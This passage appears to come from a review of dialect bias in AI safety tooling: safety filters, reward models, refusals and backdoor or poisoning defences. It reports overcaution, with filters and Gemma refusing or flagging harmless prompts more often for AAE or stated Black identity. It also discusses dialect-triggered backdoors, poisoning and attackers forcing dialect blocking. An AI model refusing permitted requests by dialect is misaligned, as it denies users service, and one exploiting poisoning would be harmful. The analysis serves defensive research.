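In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) measured both rates for safety filters in image generators. They started with 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts in SAE and had GPT-5.4 translate each into five other dialects. They then ran three text filters on all the prompts: NSFW-T, an open classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt's embedding with those of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each filter flagged.

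| Dialect | NSFW-T, harmless | NSFW-T, harmful | LatentGuard, harmless | LatentGuard, harmful | OpenAI, harmless | OpenAI, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15.6 | 71.6 | 3.8 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 30.0 |
| AAE | 32.4 | 88.1 | 8.1 | 52.4 | 0.1 | 26.9 |
| Chicano English | 43.8 | 76.1 | 2.8 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 28.2 |
| Singaporean English | 21.3 | 74.1 | 8.6 | 41.9 | 0.3 | 28.5 |
| Indian English | 15.7 | 69.4 | 1.3 | 34.6 | 0.2 | 29.8 |
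| Jamaican English | 8.0 | 73.2 | 6.5 | 41.7 | 0.2 | 25.4 |

NSFW-T has the largest false-positive gaps, 28.2 percentage points for Chicano English and 16.8 for AAE. But it flagged fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English than in SAE, so unfamiliar grammar does not always raise its score. OpenAI's service has almost no false-positive gap, so it would look fair in an audit that reported only false positives. But it missed more of the harmful prompts in every dialect than in SAE, although the difference for Indian English was tiny.

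LatentGuard caught a larger share of harmful prompts in AAE than in SAE. These detections were correct, though Kim and colleagues describe the difference as over-flagging. The difference still violates equalised odds, and the filter also wrongly flagged harmless prompts in AAE at about twice the rate it did in SAE.

To find out whether any unusual spelling would have the same effect, the researchers added random typos to the SAE prompts. They kept adding typos until each prompt's embedding had moved as far from the original as the dialect version's had. They then subtracted the effect of the typos from the effect of the dialect:

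$$\text{bias gap}=\big(\text{rate}_{\text{dialect}}-\text{rate}_{\text{SAE}}\big)-\big(\text{rate}_{\text{typo}}-\text{rate}_{\text{SAE}}\big)$$

Unusual spelling in general does not explain the NSFW-T filter's errors, since typos barely changed the share of harmless prompts it flagged. In the Chicano English comparison, typos slightly lowered that share, so the bias gap is 28.29 points, a little larger than the raw difference. The filter counts scores above 0.5 as toxic, and it gave one harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard 0.05 in SAE, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in AAE.

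Typos explain more of the other filters' results. They raised LatentGuard's false-positive rate by 3.1 points in the AAE comparison, and the dialect added only another 1.2. OpenAI's service missed 4.6 points more harm in Jamaican English, and typos account for 2.8 of those points. The control, which Kim and colleagues present as proof that filters react to dialect and not to unfamiliar text, supports that conclusion much better for NSFW-T than for the other two filters.

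The translations are another weakness. The harmless Chicano English prompts, which produced the largest gap, had an average similarity of 0.61 to their SAE originals, compared with 0.56 for pairs of different SAE prompts from the same category. The translations may therefore have changed more than style, or the embedding may represent dialect badly. In a second check, another model translated every prompt back into SAE, and the back-translations closely matched the originals in toxicity and meaning. That supports the main finding, but no native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts.

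Kim and colleagues also tested two safeguards inside an image generator. They counted a harmless image as spoiled if it matched the request much less well than the image generated without the safeguard, which is a rough measure. PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety signal to the prompt's embedding, appeared to spoil 20% of harmless images for SAE prompts, 44% for AAE and 50% for Chicano English. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image away from harmful content during generation, appeared to spoil about 1% or fewer in every dialect. The contrast suggests that a safeguard need not penalise harmless dialect prompts.

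### Reward models

Bias can also enter a chat model through its reward model, which scores answers during training so that the chat model learns to produce higher-scoring ones. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then translated the prompts and answers into AAE using grammar and pronunciation rules. All 17 models chose the better answer less often in AAE, by about four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

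Some of the errors concerned safety. When the prompt asked for a partner's phone PIN, one reward model scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a number if the text was in SAE, but below it if the text was in AAE. A chat model trained on such scores could learn weaker refusals for AAE speakers. However, the test translated both the prompts and the answers into AAE, whereas chat models normally answer in SAE. The four-point drop may therefore overstate or understate the effect when only the user writes in AAE.

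Mire and colleagues also compared the scores for SAE and AAE versions of the same text. On the machine-translated answers, all 17 models scored SAE higher. On 2,365 pairs containing real AAE, mostly tweets, six models scored the SAE version significantly higher, nine scored the AAE version significantly higher and two showed no clear difference. The strong preference for SAE in the first test may therefore partly reflect awkward translation, though tweets are also unlike the answers that reward models usually score.

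The models also favoured SAE answers to AAE prompts. AAE speakers may not mind this, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which they rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used SAE. People may want an assistant to understand their dialect without imitating it.

### Dialect and stated identity

A model might react to a user's dialect, their stated identity, or both. *Dialect vs Demographics* compares the two using prompts that ask a model to complete a sentence on a sensitive subject, such as politics or religion. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in AAE, Singaporean English or SAE.

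Stating a Black identity raised the probability of refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating a white one. This result comes only from Gemma 3, because the other model in the study never refused. Almost all of the 1,743 "refusals" were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and only 38 were clear refusals.

The study describes dialect as a "jailbreak" because AAE prompts produced far fewer refusals than prompts with a stated identity. However, AAE drew slightly more evasions than plain SAE. Out of 2,219 prompts in each condition, Gemma evaded 630 when the user claimed to be Black, 116 when the instruction was in AAE and 95 when it was in plain SAE. Dialects also differed from each other, with Singaporean English drawing only 16 evasions.

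A company that checks for bias by adding "I am Black" to its test prompts may learn little about how its model or filter treats someone who writes in African American English (AAE), so it also needs to test prompts written in AAE.

### Whether backdoor detectors share the bias

Many backdoor detectors may penalise AAE because they treat rarity as a sign of an attack, and AAE is rare in the data that language models learn from. This risk is separate from the bias in toxicity labels, which backdoor detectors generally do not learn from. Models also tend to predict SAE even after AAE text. A perplexity filter that uses such a model would probably assign high perplexity to AAE grammar and treat it as abnormal.

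ONION, which deletes one word at a time, might flag only some features of AAE. If an AAE speaker writes "I ain't never used this train ticket", deleting "never" brings the sentence closer to SAE, so its perplexity may fall enough for ONION to flag the word. "How I get my money back?" differs from SAE because it lacks "do", which no deletion can supply. Deleting "been" from "She BEEN married" might make the sentence more predictable but would also change its meaning.

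No published study appears to have tested ONION's false-positive rate on AAE or any other dialect. The closest result for a perplexity filter comes from Deas and colleagues, whose 16 data filters included one that scored text with a model trained on Wikipedia. That filter selects training documents instead of looking for triggers, so its threshold differs from a detector's.

The effect of a perplexity score on a group of writers has to be measured for each detector and language, as studies of AI-text detectors illustrate. Unlike backdoor filters, which flag high perplexity, some of these detectors flag low perplexity. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) reports that such detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native writers, whose vocabulary was less varied. Making the vocabulary more varied reduced this to 12%. *Different Time, Different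 Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) repeated the comparison in Czech and found that non-native writers' texts did not have lower perplexity and that three families of detectors showed no systematic bias.

The usual way of setting a detector's threshold would hide a dialect gap. *RAP* (2021), for example, describes choosing thresholds for ONION and two other detectors so that they rejected 0.5%, 1%, 3% or 5% of clean text overall. If a share *r* of the clean text is in AAE, the overall false-positive rate is

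$$F=(1-r)\,F_{\text{SAE}}+r\,F_{\text{AAE}}$$

If *r* is 0.1% and the false-positive rate for SAE is 1%, a detector that flagged every AAE message would still have an overall false-positive rate of only 1.1%.

The closest evidence on defences that clean training data comes from images. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested EPIc, which removes training examples whose gradients are unlike the others'. On a dataset of faces, blond men made up 0.9% of the images and poisoned examples 1%. EPIc removed both at similar rates. The lowest accuracy for any group was 41%. It rose to 55% when the researchers stopped EPIc from removing images of under-represented groups, while overall accuracy stayed at 94%.

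EPIc could plausibly do the same to dialect. *The Dialect Tax* (2026), which probed chat models for dialect, found that matched AAE and SAE texts produced less similar gradients in the untuned models than two unrelated SAE texts did. This kind of defence might therefore treat a few AAE examples in a mostly SAE dataset as isolated, though nobody seems to have tested this. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) warns that its own image defence may mark minority examples as anomalous. *FIDA* (2026), which uses features such as glasses and facial hair as triggers in face recognition, leaves the false-positive rates of backdoor defences for different groups to future work.

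Bias against dialects is well documented in content filters, although it varies between filters and dialects. Bias in backdoor detectors is a reasonable prediction, with some support from image models.

### A million prompts

Even a small false-positive rate can affect many people when attacks are rare. Suppose the train company's assistant receives a million prompts, of which ten carry a planted trigger and 50,000 are in AAE. A filter catches all ten but also flags 1% of harmless SAE prompts and 5% of harmless AAE prompts.

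| | SAE | AAE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongful flags | 9,500 | 2,500 | 12,000 |
| Share of prompts | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| Share of wrongful flags | 79% | 21% | 100% |

Only ten of about 12,010 flags are correct, or one in 1,200. In general, if a share π of prompts carries a trigger and the filter has a true-positive rate *T* and an overall false-positive rate *F*, the share of flags that are correct is

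$$P(\text{trigger}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}$$

Most flags are wrong mainly because triggers are so rare. If the company cut the flag rate for AAE prompts to 1%, the filter would flag 2,000 fewer of them, but only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only ten of the million prompts.

The assumption that a filter catches all ten triggers is also generous. In Wei and colleagues' tests, ONION flagged at most 11% of prompts with a style trigger, so it might catch one of the ten.

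Frequent users of the assistant would notice the difference most. If each message had an independent chance of being wrongly flagged, 5% for AAE speakers and about 1% for SAE speakers, 64% of AAE speakers would be wrongly flagged at least once within 20 messages, compared with 18% of SAE speakers.

### How strict to be

The strongest argument for a strict filter is that a backdoor triggered by AAE mainly harms AAE speakers. In the earlier example of a precise dialect backdoor, 98% of the affected users wrote in AAE. A company that never treated dialects differently could leave those users exposed to insults or bad medical advice while everyone else got normal service.

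A strict filter can also be worthwhile when one successful attack would do serious harm. The filter in the example makes 1,200 wrongful flags for every trigger it catches. That is too many if the trigger adds an advertisement to one reply, but it could be justified if the trigger makes an agent send out a customer database and a wrongful flag delays someone by a few seconds. Sabadin and colleagues argue that lowering a filter's sensitivity for a dialect also reduces its speakers' protection from real harm, and OpenAI's moderation service already missed more harmful prompts when they were written in dialect.

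But the case for strictness assumes that the filter works. Perplexity filters catch few style triggers, so a stricter threshold might mostly produce more wrongful flags. A filter that did recognise a dialect trigger would have to flag nearly everyone who used the dialect. If a backdoor activated on 90% of 50,000 AAE messages, blocking the dialect would replace 45,000 bad answers with 50,000 refusals, and the attacker would still have cut AAE speakers off from the service.

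An attacker might even try to get a dialect blocked. If companies responded to a suspected dialect trigger this way, a few conspicuous poisoned examples could be enough to deny service to the dialect's speakers, whether or not the backdoor worked.

Wrongful flags also harm people in ways that counting the flags doesn't measure. Mire and colleagues cite interviews in which AAE speakers described frustration with language technology and the extra work of switching to SAE to get better results. Constantly writing in someone else's dialect is a lasting burden, unlike taking off a pair of glasses for a face scanner.

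### Block, rewrite, review or repair

Blocking is the easiest defence to build and usually the worst for users. It gives them no answer and leaves the backdoor in the model. It makes sense mainly as a short-term measure, when the company knows a trigger is active and the possible harm is severe. Even then, switching everyone to another model would protect AAE speakers without refusing them service.

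Rewriting prompts into SAE keeps the service available and might remove the trigger, but like any paraphrase, it can change a message's meaning. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research in which language models often distorted the sentiment of AAE text, so the rewriting model may also serve AAE speakers worse. A company that rewrote only AAE messages would also need a dialect detector, which would make mistakes and would in effect guess many customers' race.

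A less intrusive version gives the rewritten text only to the content filter and the original to the assistant. The back-translation check by Kim and colleagues gives some reason for optimism, because once a model had translated the prompts back into SAE, their toxicity scores were nearly the same as the originals'. But those prompts were first written in SAE, so they were probably easier to restore than messages written by AAE speakers. Filtering the rewritten text would reduce wrongful flags, but a dialect trigger would still reach the assistant.

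Sending flagged prompts to human reviewers avoids a final refusal, but it still causes delay and exposes private messages. At one minute each, 12,000 flags would take 200 hours to review, and the reviewers would find only ten triggers. After so many false alarms, they might well miss some. Reviewers can also share the prejudices of the people who label training data. The result from Sap and colleagues suggests that telling reviewers the likely dialect could help, at least when they judge whether a message is offensive.

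The company could reduce the delay and the workload by reviewing outputs instead of prompts, and only where a mistake would be serious. A new link in a refund answer, or a command to send customer data elsewhere, is suspicious regardless of the customer's dialect. Reviewing outputs works less well for stereotyped answers or slightly worse advice, which a reviewer may not notice in a single reply.

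Repairing the model puts the burden on the company rather than on its customers, who don't have to change how they write if the repair removes the backdoor. But researchers have not tested the repair methods on a dialect trigger, and a repair that relies mostly on SAE data could worsen answers to ordinary AAE prompts. The company should test each dialect separately for answer quality and any remaining backdoor, and include AAE prompts with good answers in the repair data.

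### Balancing the safety data

The most direct way to fix a biased content filter is to train it on more dialect examples. Kim and colleagues did this with new classifiers based on the same small language model as NSFW-T. They kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the share written in SAE, dividing the rest among the five other dialects.

They compared ordinary training with two alternatives. One kept the same data but drew equally from each combination of dialect and label when choosing examples for each training step. The other, called GroupDRO, added an objective that minimises the loss of whichever group *g* currently has the highest average:

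$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}L\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),y_i\big)$$

where *n_g* is the number of examples in the group. The table shows averages over ten training runs. The gap is the average size of the difference between each dialect's false-positive rate and that of SAE.

| Training data | Method | False-positive gap, in points | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
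| 100% SAE | Ordinary | 11.5 | 68.2% |
| 99.5% SAE | Ordinary | 5.2 | 84.6% |
| 99.5% SAE | Balanced sampling | 3.0 | 90.8% |
| 99.5% SAE | GroupDRO | 2.9 | 91.5% |
| 99% SAE | Ordinary | 0.1 | 99.5% |
| Equal shares | Ordinary | 0.0 | 99.95% |

A small amount of dialect text made a large difference. The training set had roughly 4,150 prompts, so a 1% share is about 40 prompts across five dialects. At a 0.5% share, balanced sampling reduced the gap from 5.2 to 3.0 points, and the worst-group objective added almost nothing. Results at that share varied so much between runs that even the benefit of balanced sampling is uncertain.

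Real filters will probably need much more than 40 examples. The harmful prompts in this experiment came from one dataset and the harmless ones were picture captions from another, so a classifier could score nearly 100% by telling the two datasets apart. The same model also translated both the training and the test prompts. The experiment shows that missing dialect data can cause a false-positive gap and that adding some can close it, but it provides little evidence of how well this would work on messages from real speakers.

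The added data should include both harmful and harmless messages in each dialect. If all the new AAE examples were harmless, the filter could learn to treat AAE as a sign of safety and start to miss abuse. The source of the text matters too. In the web collection that Deas and colleagues examined, AAE speakers judged that 51% of the texts with AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and that about a quarter of the AAE texts left after filtering reinforced stereotypes. Adding more of this text to a safety dataset could make the filter worse, so developers would do better to pay AAE speakers to write and check examples.

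Automatic balancing also carries a security risk. Some methods work without dialect labels by giving more weight to the examples a model gets wrong, on the theory that these come from under-represented groups. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that one such method, Just Train Twice, selected at least 98% of the poisoned images for extra weight, and about 95% or more of the smallest legitimate group. On the faces dataset, a backdoor succeeded 97.7% of the time after this training, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poisoned images from receiving extra weight.

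Combining this kind of balancing with a poisoning defence did not solve the problem. A defence strict enough to stop the attack removed too much of the minority group for balancing to help, while a looser one left enough poisoned examples for balancing to give them extra weight. Both methods select unusual examples, and neither can separate those that are unusual because of an attacker from those that are unusual because of who wrote them.

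Developers can supply some of that missing information by recording where examples come from. They could give extra weight only to AAE messages whose writers they know and whose labels AAE speakers have checked, and leave unverified text at its normal weight. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest giving poisoning defences a small, clean reference set that represents every group, but warn that it may be difficult to collect. No published work has tested either proposal on dialect triggers.
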